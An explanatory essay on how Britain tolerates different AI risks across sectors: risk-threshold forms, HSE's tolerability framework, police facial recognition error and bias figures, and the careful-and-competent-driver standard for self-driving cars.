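# Why One Government Tolerates Very Different AI Risks in Different Sectors

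## What a risk threshold is and how two can be compared

Most governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) sector by sector. Transport officials decide how safe a self-driving car has to be, health regulators do the same for software that reads scans, and the police work under their own rules. One government can therefore tolerate very different amounts of risk from different AI systems, sometimes without anyone having intended it.

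Britain was in this position in the autumn of 2026. The government had proposed a driving standard for self-driving cars in a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), had new proposals on police facial recognition, and had accepted a plan for medical AI. It had nothing comparable for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and go into many products. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report of 18 November, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, the first of which is "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds".

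A risk threshold is a stated limit beyond which a regulator or company treats a risk as unacceptable or must act on it. Risk here combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses the term more narrowly, for limits that state both a likelihood and a severity, and treats these as one of several kinds of "risk acceptance criteria". Comparing sectors requires the wider sense because many AI rules state neither quantity. For example, the risk categories in the European Union's AI Act do not specify probabilities.

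### Five forms of threshold

The simplest form of risk threshold is a number. American aviation guidance from 1988, which Koessler and colleagues cite, sets a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for any failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the arithmetic behind the figure. The objective is less than one accident per 10 million flight-hours for all of an aircraft's systems together, and the calculation assumes that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the risk equally among them gives 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour. The one-in-a-billion limit therefore applies to a single failure condition, and the objective for all the systems together is 100 times higher.

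No manufacturer could demonstrate such a rate by test flying, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers have to calculate it, and a later circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, *AC 25.1309-1B*, has sections on calculating the average probability per flight-hour and on justifying the assumptions and data. Aviation regulators also rely on design principles. Older European guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, sets out principles such as backup engines and hydraulic systems, with a warning that any one principle is seldom enough.

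A regulator can also set a human baseline, which requires a machine to perform at least as well as a specified kind of person. Britain's proposed standard for self-driving cars would require them to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, according to the *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*. The government's press release, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), describes this as a higher bar than the average driver. A human baseline lets officials avoid announcing how many deaths they would accept. The standard still implies a number, but finding it requires measuring how often such a driver crashes.

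Other regulators weigh risk against benefit. In shipping, Koessler and colleagues report, regulators worked out how much benefit society should get in return for the risk of one death. The regulators calculated this ratio for aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, using company revenues as the measure of benefit, and then applied it to ships. Weighing alone sets no upper limit on risk, so a quite dangerous activity may be allowed if it is useful enough. The method also depends on measuring the benefit, and Koessler and colleagues doubt that revenue would capture what AI might contribute to fields such as basic science.

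Some thresholds are triggers, which are based on a property of the system rather than a measurement of harm. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) counts as posing "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. Its provider then faces closer scrutiny and has to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but may still sell it.

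The last form is a ban. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of safety at work, gives the example of 2-naphthylamine in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). This chemical is a potent carcinogen, and exposure is very hard to control because it turns readily from solid to vapour. Regulations of 1967 therefore prohibited its manufacture and use. HSE describes such bans as relatively rare.

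### Why capability thresholds are easier to apply and say less

Companies developing frontier models have mostly chosen capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model can do, such as giving a novice working instructions for a biological weapon. These serve as a proxy for the harm the model is likely to cause. By mid-2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies of this type. A risk threshold would instead limit the risk of harm directly. Koessler and colleagues offer a template in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

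The capability threshold is easier to apply because the developer can test the model directly. Risk is much harder to estimate because there is little data from past incidents, the worst outcomes are rare, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence on who might want to misuse them. Training compute is even easier to measure than capability, but it is less directly related to harm. Koessler and colleagues treat compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk, and they would use compute only as an initial filter.

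A capability threshold does not account for how many people want to do harm, whether they can get access to the model or how well society has prepared, though the risk depends on all three. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 2%. If somebody attempts such an attack once in ten years, the model adds one successful attack per thousand years. If there are a hundred attempts a year, it adds one every year, a thousandfold difference in risk from the same capability. Koessler and colleagues thought that companies in 2024 were mostly asking whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paying little attention to how likely that was, which can make a threshold too strict. A company may also set its limits for cyberattacks and biological weapons at quite different levels of risk without noticing, because the two limits are not measured in the same unit.

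They propose deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A company or regulator would state the acceptable risk, map the ways a model could lead to harm, and look for the level of capability at which the estimated risk exceeds the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and day-to-day decisions are based mainly on it. They want the risk threshold to inform those decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve. This approach seems sensible to me, though it depends on someone first stating how much risk is acceptable.

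### Five questions to put to every threshold

Thresholds in different forms can be compared by asking the same questions about each: which harm counts, what baseline it is measured against, how much of it is allowed, who decides, and who must prove that the threshold is met and when.

Two similar rules can look different because they group harms differently. American rules for rocket launches once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The new limit looks three times laxer, but it is nearly the same because the old limits added up to 90 in a million. The period a limit covers also matters. Koessler and colleagues note that a twelve-month limit on AI risk would miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop. A fatality rate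 can't measure harms that involve no deaths, such as the scanning of people's faces in public places without their consent, which is among the concerns in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026).

The baseline is whatever a regulator compares the system's risk with, such as a human driver, an existing device or a world without the system. Where AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the marginal risk, meaning the risk a system adds to what already exists. They would measure that risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks kills far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Whether the baseline should include competitors' models is less clear. If it includes models that competitors are expected to release, each company can justify behaving recklessly by claiming that the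 others will too.

Regulators have decided how much risk to allow by looking at the risks people already run in daily life, copying other industries, or weighing costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied other industries, which may be why so many use the same figure for the risk to one person, a one in a million chance of death per year. They agree much less about societal risk, the risk of one event that kills or harms many people. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable frequency for an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million per year, in British rules on transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion, in Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels. These limits differ by a factor of 100,000 and neither concerns AI, so a wide gap between two AI rules need not be due to AI either.

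Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to decide how much risk is acceptable, and point out that companies already decide this implicitly whenever they release a model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee likewise wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

The burden of proof can matter as much as the threshold's value. A limit is far stricter if a manufacturer must show it meets the limit before selling anything than if a regulator must prove a breach after an accident. But a company that supplies its own proof has a reason to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, dividing the estimate among separate assessors. For a biological attack, each would judge one stage, from the idea through acquisition to release, so that none of them controls the total.

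### Britain's tolerability framework

Britain has had general answers to most of these questions outside AI for decades. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) developed them for nuclear power in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, first published in 1988, and extended them in 2001 to all risks covered by health and safety law.

The framework sorts risks into three bands. HSE rules out an activity in the unacceptable band, whatever its benefits, unless somebody can make it safer or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. People put up with a risk in the tolerable band for its benefits, on the understanding that those responsible control it. HSE says that tolerable does not mean acceptable to everyone. Risks in the broadly acceptable band are so small that HSE would not usually ask for further action to reduce them.

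| Boundary | Yearly risk of death to one person |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable above this level, for workers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Unacceptable above this level, for members of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below this level, for both | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The limit for the public is ten times stricter than the limit for workers, and applies to people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". HSE calls all these figures guidelines and concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite". For example, the death rate in construction in 1999/2000 was 1 in 21,438, far below the limit for workers.

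In practice, firms are constrained mainly by a separate duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A firm below the upper limit has to keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. HSE expects established good practice as a minimum, whatever the risk estimate. Where an activity is too unusual to have established good practice, or could end in disaster, HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* sets out what HSE staff should look for in the firm's own demonstration that it has done enough. Critics say the duty is vague and encourages excessive caution, but it requires firms that already meet the limit to keep considering further precautions.

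Limits on individual risk can be met even when the risk of a large accident is too high. A chemical plant near a town of 50,000 people might have a one in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 of them at random. Each resident's yearly risk would be one in a million, on the edge of broadly acceptable. For such cases, HSE has a criterion for societal risk, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year. The accident in this example is five times as frequent as that limit. HSE derived the criterion from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk ministers judged just tolerable after improvements and a discussion in Parliament. It applies directly only to major industrial sites, and HSE warns that it may not hold even for burst dams or crushes in sports grounds.

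HSE also varies its own limits. It advises against permission for new housing near a chemical plant if a hypothetical resident's yearly risk of death would be above 10 in a million, a tenth of the general limit for the public. Refusing permission for houses that do not yet exist costs relatively little, while making an existing site safer can cost a great deal. HSE says it aims for consistency between regulators, but that "consistency does not mean uniformity". On that view, a difference between two limits is not evidence of a mistake unless we also know what each limit would cost to meet and what it protects.

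The aviation figure can also be converted to HSE's scale. The objective for all of an aircraft's systems is one accident in 10 million flight-hours. If every such accident kills everyone on board, a passenger who flies 100 hours a year runs a yearly risk of death of one in 100,000, which is a tenth of HSE's limit for the public and ten times the broadly acceptable level. This calculation leaves out pilot error and weather, and it is possible only because both rules are stated as rates and concern deaths.

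## Police facial recognition in Britain

British police use facial recognition in three ways. Live systems scan the faces of passers-by and compare them with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. After a crime, retrospective searches compare a picture of an unknown suspect with a database of custody photographs. Officers can also use a phone to photograph someone and run a search on the spot. No Act of Parliament limits how often any of these may be wrong. In practice, the limit comes mostly from the match setting, a number the police choose in the software.

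### From a face to an alert

In a live deployment, a camera films people as they walk through a chosen stretch of street. Software finds the faces in the video and ignores those that are too small or turned too far away. It converts each remaining face into a template, a list of numbers that represents its features, and compares this with the template of every photograph on the watchlist. If the similarity score for any comparison is above the match setting, the software alerts an officer, who looks at the two images and decides whether to stop the person.

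Raising the match threshold reduces false alerts but misses more suspects, because the scores of correct and incorrect matches overlap. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) found that, in searches of still photographs, two different people could score as high as 0.653, even excluding a pair of identical twins. In thirteen searches the right person scored lower than that, typically because of reflections in glasses or shadows over the eyes. A threshold above 0.653 would have prevented every wrong match in that test but also lost those thirteen correct ones.

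### The 2023 test of the London system

Mansfield works at the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. The laboratory tested NEC's NeoFace V4, the software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using. It recruited 405 people, mostly through agencies for acting extras, with a group of police cadets to cover the under-18s. In July and August 2022, the participants walked past the cameras at five real deployments, four in central London and one in Cardiff, among crowds of about 132,000.

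The laboratory later replayed the video against a watchlist of 178,000 custody photographs, about 20 times larger than any the police had used on the street. False alerts are rare, so a normal watchlist would have produced too few to study. The participants made about 4,000 passes. Mansfield ignored matches between the rest of the crowd and the custody photographs because nobody could establish which were correct.

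At the software's default match setting of 0.60, 12 of the 4,000 passes by people not on the watchlist set off a false alert, a rate of 0.30%. A watchlist of 10,000 gives the software 17.8 times fewer chances to make a mistake than the one tested, so Mansfield divided the rate by 17.8 and got 0.017%, or about one in 6,000. With a watchlist of 1,000, more typical of South Wales, the rate falls to about one in 60,000. The system recognised people on the watchlist in 89% of their passes.

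These figures come from a run in which the laboratory had loosened the rules on which faces to process. The table gives Mansfield's results under the original rules, which make the settings comparable. The last column shows each rate multiplied by three million, roughly the number of faces the Metropolitan Police scan in a year.

| Match setting | Passes by watchlisted people recognised | False alert rate, watchlist of 10,000 | Expected false alerts in 3 million faces |
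|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 0.065% | 1,950 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.027% | 810 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.014% | 420 |
| 0.62 | 82% | below 0.004% | below 120 |
| 0.64 | 79% | below 0.004% | below 120 |

The laboratory saw no false alerts at a threshold of 0.64. The table lists the rate as "below 0.004%" rather than zero because 4,000 passes without an error can't rule out a rate of about one in 1,300 against the large watchlist. That is equivalent to 0.004% against a watchlist of 10,000. Even that limit may be too low, since about 400 people made all the passes and some faces are much more prone to false matches than others.

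The system was also less accurate in crowds, recognising 85% of people on the watchlist when the area in front of the camera was crowded and 91% when it was fairly quiet. On the busiest day it did worst with short people, probably because others hid them from the camera.

A legal limit would have to apply to the error rate itself, because a match setting is a proxy for risk, much as a capability threshold is for a frontier model. A law that fixed the setting at 0.60 would not fix the false alert rate, which changes tenfold between a watchlist of 1,000 and one of 10,000. Scores from different products are also not equivalent, and the laboratory has tested at least one other live system, as the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* records.

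### Differences between ethnic groups

In the 2023 test, false alerts fell unevenly across ethnic groups, most clearly at low match settings. At a setting of 0.56, 33 participants set off at least one false alert. Of these, 22 were Black, eight Asian and three White, although White people made 45% of the passes. For a watchlist of 10,000 with the same ethnic mix as London arrests, Mansfield estimated that the false alert rate at 0.56 would be one in 920 for Black women and less than one in 10,000 for White women. He found statistically significant differences at 0.58 and 0.56 but not at 0.60 or above, and recommended a setting of at least 0.60 where operations allow.

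The lack of a statistically significant difference at 0.60 is less reassuring than it may sound, because a test in which only seven people set off false alerts could easily miss a real difference. Four of the seven were Asian and three were Black. If false alerts were equally likely for everyone, the chance that none of the seven would be White is about 1.5%, although choosing this comparison after seeing the result makes it look more striking than it is. An academic who had led an independent review of police use of the technology made a similar objection, saying the study did not substantiate claims that the system was free of bias, according to *Expert rejects Met police claim that study backs bias-free live facial recognition*.

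### Results on the street

The Metropolitan Police's latest annual report covers September 2024 to September 2025. Live facial recognition led to 962 arrests in that period, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports more than three million faces scanned and ten false alerts in the same period, a false alert rate of 0.0003%, or one in 300,000. For the calendar year 2025, the South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports more than 3.5 million faces scanned and 1,010 arrests. The force's most recent yearly count of false alerts is 12, none of which led to an arrest.

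At the laboratory's rate for the default setting, one false alert in 6,000 faces, the force would have had 500 false alerts in three million faces. Its actual rate was about 50 times lower, probably in large part because of the match setting. The force has a minimum of 0.60 but typically uses 0.64, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, and at 0.64 the laboratory could say only that the rate was low. The force had one false alert for every 96 arrests, whereas at 0.56 the expected total would have been 1,950, or about two for every arrest.

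Figures from street use don't include missed suspects, because nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past without an alert. In the test, the system missed people on the watchlist in 21% of passes at a setting of 0.64.

Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The force called this a very small sample and said the imbalance was not statistically significant. But even if half of all the people scanned had been Black, eight or more of ten independent false alerts would involve Black people only about one time in 18. A proper test would need the ethnic make-up of the crowds and the watchlists. Either way, very few people were affected, which is a better argument for the force's position than the lack of statistical significance.

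### The setting that police raised and then lowered

The software used to search the Police National Database compares a picture of a suspect with more than 19 million custody photographs and returns a list of candidates for officers to review. A false match mainly affects someone whose photograph is in the database, and they may become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives results for the database's software, made by the company Cognitec. The laboratory reused the photographs from 2022, with a reference database of about 180,000 images. When it searched for people who were not in that database, at a match setting of 0.80, the software returned at least one wrong candidate in 2.7% of searches. The average conceals very large differences:

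| Person in the picture | Searches with a false match at 0.80 |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

At a setting of 0.90, the software produced no false matches for any group and still found 91.9% of people who were in the database, compared with 99.0% at 0.80. At 0.90 it found 98% of the Asian people in the database, 91% of the White people and 87% of the Black people. The real database is about a hundred times larger than the one in the test, so false matches at any setting should be considerably more common in practice.

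Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a December 2025 report by Wilding and Boffey that draws on internal documents. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold for matches, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced potential matches then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

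It is hard to say how much the forces had lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the setting from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the rate of correct matches by only seven percentage points, which would suggest that many of the vanished leads were wrong. But the test photographs were mostly sharp and well posed. Images from real crimes are often worse, and blurred images lower the scores of correct matches, so a high setting may also have removed many good leads. The Home Office, the interior ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, and the council refused to tell the journalists which setting the database was using.

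By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people the police had questioned by mistake. Officers also review the list and can reject a wrong candidate, but the laboratory did not test how well they do this. It found that the choice of pictures to search can affect who appears on the lists more than the software's bias does.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, learned of the problem only in late November 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs did. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

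A replacement from another supplier, Idemia, did much better. It found everyone it should have and made no false matches in any group across a range of settings, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. The Home Office had expected a new algorithm to be in use in 2026 but now says forces can introduce one from 2027. If the new software performs as well on real images, police will no longer have to give up leads to reduce bias.

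### What the courts have required

The leading case is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, which the Court of Appeal decided in August 2020. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident supported by the human rights organisation Liberty, challenged the force's use of live facial recognition. The court ruled against the force because its policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. Its data protection impact assessment was deficient as a result. The force had also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as its equality duty required. The court did not object to the technology as such, and found the effect on Bridges's own privacy proportionate.

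*Bridges* therefore requires police to have clear rules and to check for bias, but sets no threshold for unacceptable error or bias. The Home Office funded the London test a year after the judgment.

Wilding and Boffey mention a later case against the Metropolitan Police by Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime. The cameras had wrongly identified him, and he says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. The force has since won a judicial review of its live facial recognition policy. It says the court found that the policy complied with human rights law and contained clear and effective safeguards. A force can thus satisfy the courts with a policy it wrote itself, including the minimum match setting.

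### The November 2026 proposals

The government concedes that the existing rules are a patchwork. It consulted on a new law from December 2025 to February 2026 and responded on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises a statutory framework for facial recognition and similar technologies, with specific powers and duties for the bodies that use them. A new independent body would take over and expand the work of the existing oversight bodies. The government intends to legislate through the Police Reform Bill, which had not reached Parliament by mid-November.

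Under the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police could use facial recognition only when intelligence suggests that wanted people may be in an area, and independent testers would have to check the technology for bias by age, sex and race. A statutory code of practice would set standards for every force. In extreme cases, an oversight body could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology.

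These announced measures set no maximum false alert rate, no minimum match setting and no limit on the difference in error rates between ethnic groups, though the code of practice could add them later. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who currently oversees police use of the technology, supports the plan but lists what is missing from it in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He asks how national technical standards will emerge, how necessity and proportionality will be measured, and who will judge whether a particular technology is effective and acceptable.

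Public opinion does not provide an acceptable rate of false alerts either. The Home Office drew on a nationally representative survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales, which asked about their awareness of facial recognition, how acceptable they found its different uses and their concerns. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the Home Office also received 1,261 completed online responses and 588 emails to its consultation, which it did not treat as representative. The Metropolitan Police say that around 80% of Londoners support live facial recognition, but this figure does not show whether those supporters think one false alert in 6,000 is too many.

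### The dispute over accuracy and surveillance

The police see large benefits and few errors. The Metropolitan Police credit live facial recognition with more than 2,100 arrests and more than 1,400 charges or cautions since the start of 2024. Of those arrests, 24% were for violence against women and girls. Trained officers review every alert before anyone acts on it. Sir Mark Rowley, who leads the force, does not want Parliament to over-regulate a tool that officers use to catch dangerous people.

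Civil liberties groups object to the scanning itself as well as to its mistakes. Responding to the laboratory's test, Big Brother Watch (2023) called it "suspicionless mass surveillance" and said that settings police can change are poor protection against bias. The later history of the national database supports that second point. Big Brother Watch's *Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) complains that the technology has spread without specific legislation. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes a law inspired by the European Union's AI Act, which restricts live police use to listed purposes. It also recommends that someone independent of the police authorise each use.

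Better software would address only part of this objection. In the year to September 2025 the Metropolitan Police scanned over 3,000 faces for each arrest, and even a perfect system would still scan thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. Correct alerts can also lead police to stop people they have no reason to arrest. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, officers used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them.

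An error rate alone can't show whether a facial recognition deployment is worthwhile, as two recent trials illustrate. Fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, scanned 470,000 people and produced one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*, and the Home Office credits them with 173 arrests. Police on London's railways scanned more than 500,000 faces with one false match, but made no arrests as a direct result. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, puts the cost of the rail trial at £320,000. The false alert rates were almost the same, so a legal limit on that rate would have allowed both trials or barred both.

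The police evidence that facial recognition reduces crime is weaker than the evidence that it leads to arrests. During the pilot, recorded crime in Croydon fell by 10.5% from the previous year, but the Home Office gives no figures for similar areas without cameras. Some of the people arrested might also have been caught anyway.

### How police facial recognition answers the five questions

Police and the laboratory measure two harms: false alerts and their uneven spread between groups. Human rights law also treats scanning innocent people as a harm, but one to be justified case by case rather than counted. Missed suspects matter too, and police accepted more bias on the national database in order to miss fewer of them.

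Police facial recognition has no fixed baseline. The laboratory compared match settings and ethnic groups with one another. Police do not have to show that the cameras make fewer mistakes than officers who look for wanted people using photographs. That comparison would be the closest equivalent to the human standard for self-driving cars.

The law sets no numerical limit on errors. The Metropolitan Police's own minimum match threshold of 0.60 is loose. With a watchlist of 10,000, it would allow around 500 false alerts in three million faces, 50 times as many as the force produces now.

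Each force currently decides how to run its live system, and the National Police Chiefs' Council made the decisions about the national database. Either can change a setting without asking Parliament or a regulator. The new oversight body would advise on standards, but it is still undecided whether it could set a binding error rate.

*Bridges* requires police to look into possible bias, and police and the Home Office have paid for independent tests. But the London test took place two years after the Metropolitan Police began using live facial recognition operationally, and police chiefs received the laboratory's findings on the current database software in 2024, when it had been in use since 2021. Anyone who thinks the risk is too high has to go to court after the cameras are running. The proposed law would make independent testing compulsory, but without a stated limit, a system would not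 have to achieve any particular result to pass.

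## Self-driving cars in Britain

Unlike police facial recognition, self-driving cars have a safety standard set by Act of Parliament, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act also bars the government from authorising any self-driving car until both Houses have approved a statement of safety principles. The scheme is not yet in force. Simon Lightwood, a transport minister, told Parliament in the *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the statement would come before it in 2027. The government expects the rest of the framework to be in place in the second half of that year.

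### The self-driving test

A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if its maker intends it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously when its equipment controls it and nobody is watching the road in order to step in immediately, so driver-assistance systems that need constant supervision do not count. The Act defines "safely" as "to an acceptably safe standard" and "legally" as with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, but sets no numerical threshold for either.

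The test applies to particular places and conditions. A car might pass on motorways in dry weather and fail in a city centre, so its authorisation has to specify where and when it may drive itself. The Transport Secretary authorises a single vehicle or a whole type after a separate technical check called type approval. A designated company then has general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to the standard.

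When judging whether a vehicle is safe, the Transport Secretary must have particular regard to the statement of safety principles. The Act requires the statement to serve two aims:

- authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers
- roads in Great Britain will be safer with these vehicles than they would otherwise be

A fleet could achieve the first aim without achieving the second. Suppose self-driving cars replaced all human driving and caused 20% fewer deaths per mile. If cheap driverless travel led people to travel 25% more miles, the number of deaths would stay the same, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The Transport Secretary must publish a yearly report on the vehicles' performance, starting with the 12 months after the first authorisation. Under the draft statement, this monitoring covers both aims.

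### Why the government chose the careful and competent driver

The standard goes back to a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform. The government's consultation paper of June 2026, *Automated vehicles*, lists the three standards they considered:

1. matching the safety of a competent and careful driver
2. matching a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault
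3. beating the average driver's safety overall

The first is the legal benchmark for whether a person is driving safely, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. The second looks stricter, since even careful people sometimes cause accidents. The third is the loosest, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Everyone who responded to the Commissions wanted self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. The Commissions recommended leaving the choice to ministers, and the last government then proposed the first standard. In its consultation, 56% of respondents supported this and 39% opposed it. Several wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet the proposed one or that it would reduce collisions.

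The Act allows a standard "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent drivers, and the draft statement sets equivalence as the minimum. The statement comes closest to defining these drivers in its tenth principle, under which any human data a company uses for comparison should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow traffic rules. That describes an ordinary driver on a good day more than an expert. How far this standard exceeds the average driver's depends on how much of the harm on British roads comes from drink, distraction and lawbreaking, which the consultation paper does not estimate.

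The government has not set the standard above "careful and competent" partly because nobody has defined a higher one. When officials asked what a higher standard would involve, many of the behaviours people suggested were the same as those for a careful and competent driver. A stricter British rule would also impose requirements on manufacturers beyond those in the new UN regulation on automated driving. The government expects this to delay the cars and the safety benefits it hopes they will bring.

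Some respondents asked for a numerical safety target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government replies that small, local deployments will not provide enough data for such a target for some years. It also says there is no agreed benchmark, because risk varies between types of road and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions reliably. Casualty figures also arrive too late to help the Transport Secretary decide whether to authorise a car.

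A limit on deaths would be very hard to apply because there is so little data. Suppose careful drivers were involved in one death per 200 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to cover 600 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that its rate was no higher. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had driven 56.7 million miles with no human at the wheel by January 2025, less than a tenth of that. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a limit on injury crashes could be checked over far fewer miles. The government already cites Waymo's injury record as evidence that the technology can be safe.

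Officials could also use a figure in their yearly monitoring, even if it came too late for the first authorisations. To report on whether the cars are as safe as careful drivers, they will need to estimate how safe careful drivers are. The Transport Secretary could add a figure later, since a revised statement takes effect after 40 days unless either House objects. The European Union already has an indicative figure for fully automated vehicles.

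### From a careful driver to a list of behaviours

The draft statement has ten principles rather than a number. Most describe how a car should drive. It should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the road and the weather, and behave predictably. It should also take particular care around vulnerable people and respond safely to the emergency services. Two principles address problems specific to machines, saying that the system should stay within the conditions it was designed for and suit the territory where it operates. Only the sixth, that self-driving vehicles should "improve road safety in Great Britain for all", is mainly about results.

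Examiners can observe most of this. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs Britain's driving tests, has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency to adapt its examiners' assessment framework to automated vehicles. The agencies will first use it for vehicles in commercial pilots. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar method for automated lane keeping. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, which seems much more demanding than the British standard.

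The approach depends on the government's stated assumption that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers, and the roads will be safer overall. This is plausible, but there are reasons to doubt that it always holds.

One difficulty, seen in human drivers, is that a short demonstration of good driving evidently misses much of what keeps people safe. Everyone with a full licence has passed a driving test, yet people aged 17 to 24 are involved in about 20% of collisions. A government study of new drivers found that their safety improved significantly in the months after they passed. The government's summary of responses to its 2025 call for evidence, also titled *Automated vehicles*, reports both findings.

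Software might be even harder than a person to judge from a sample of its driving. An examiner who sees a person handle ten junctions well can reasonably assume that the person would also recognise an overturned lorry. Software may handle thousands of junctions perfectly and then misread something that any human would understand. Respondents to the call for evidence warned that automated vehicles might be consistently wrong in certain situations, or fail to detect that they had misinterpreted one. A fault in shared software could also affect every car in a fleet, whereas a careless driver endangers only people nearby. Simulation helps because engineers can run far more situations than any driving test contains, but they have to think of the relevant situations first.

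Some evidence connects observable driving with crashes. In October 2026 the European Commission presented an analysis of a dataset containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The analysis tested how well simple measures could tell crashes from normal driving. Given one example of each, the distance to the vehicle in front would pick out the crash about 88% of the time and the time left before a collision about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These measures could be useful warning signs, but the gap ahead naturally shrinks just before many collisions, so the result doesn't establish that a fleet that usually keeps its distance will kill fewer people.

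One respondent thought that very cautious automated cars might provoke human drivers into driving more aggressively, and rural drivers in government workshops raised a similar worry about cars that rigidly obey the Highway Code. The government expects safer roads partly because human error contributed to 88% of recorded collisions in 2020. But automated cars will make errors of their own, so 88% is not an estimate of the collisions they would prevent. Driving behaviour is a proxy for risk, as capability is for a frontier model, and the yearly monitoring will have to establish how good a proxy it is.

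### The argument that the standard is too low

The 2025 call for evidence drew 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. Several respondents considered the "careful and competent" standard too low. They thought it implied that the government accepted the present number of deaths and serious injuries, and they thought it unambitious to hold a machine with better sensors and no fatigue to a human standard. Some compared cars with trains and aircraft, where the public expects much more. Suggestions included requiring cars to be ten times safer than human drivers and requiring them to react faster than the 1.6 seconds that courts consider reasonable for a person.

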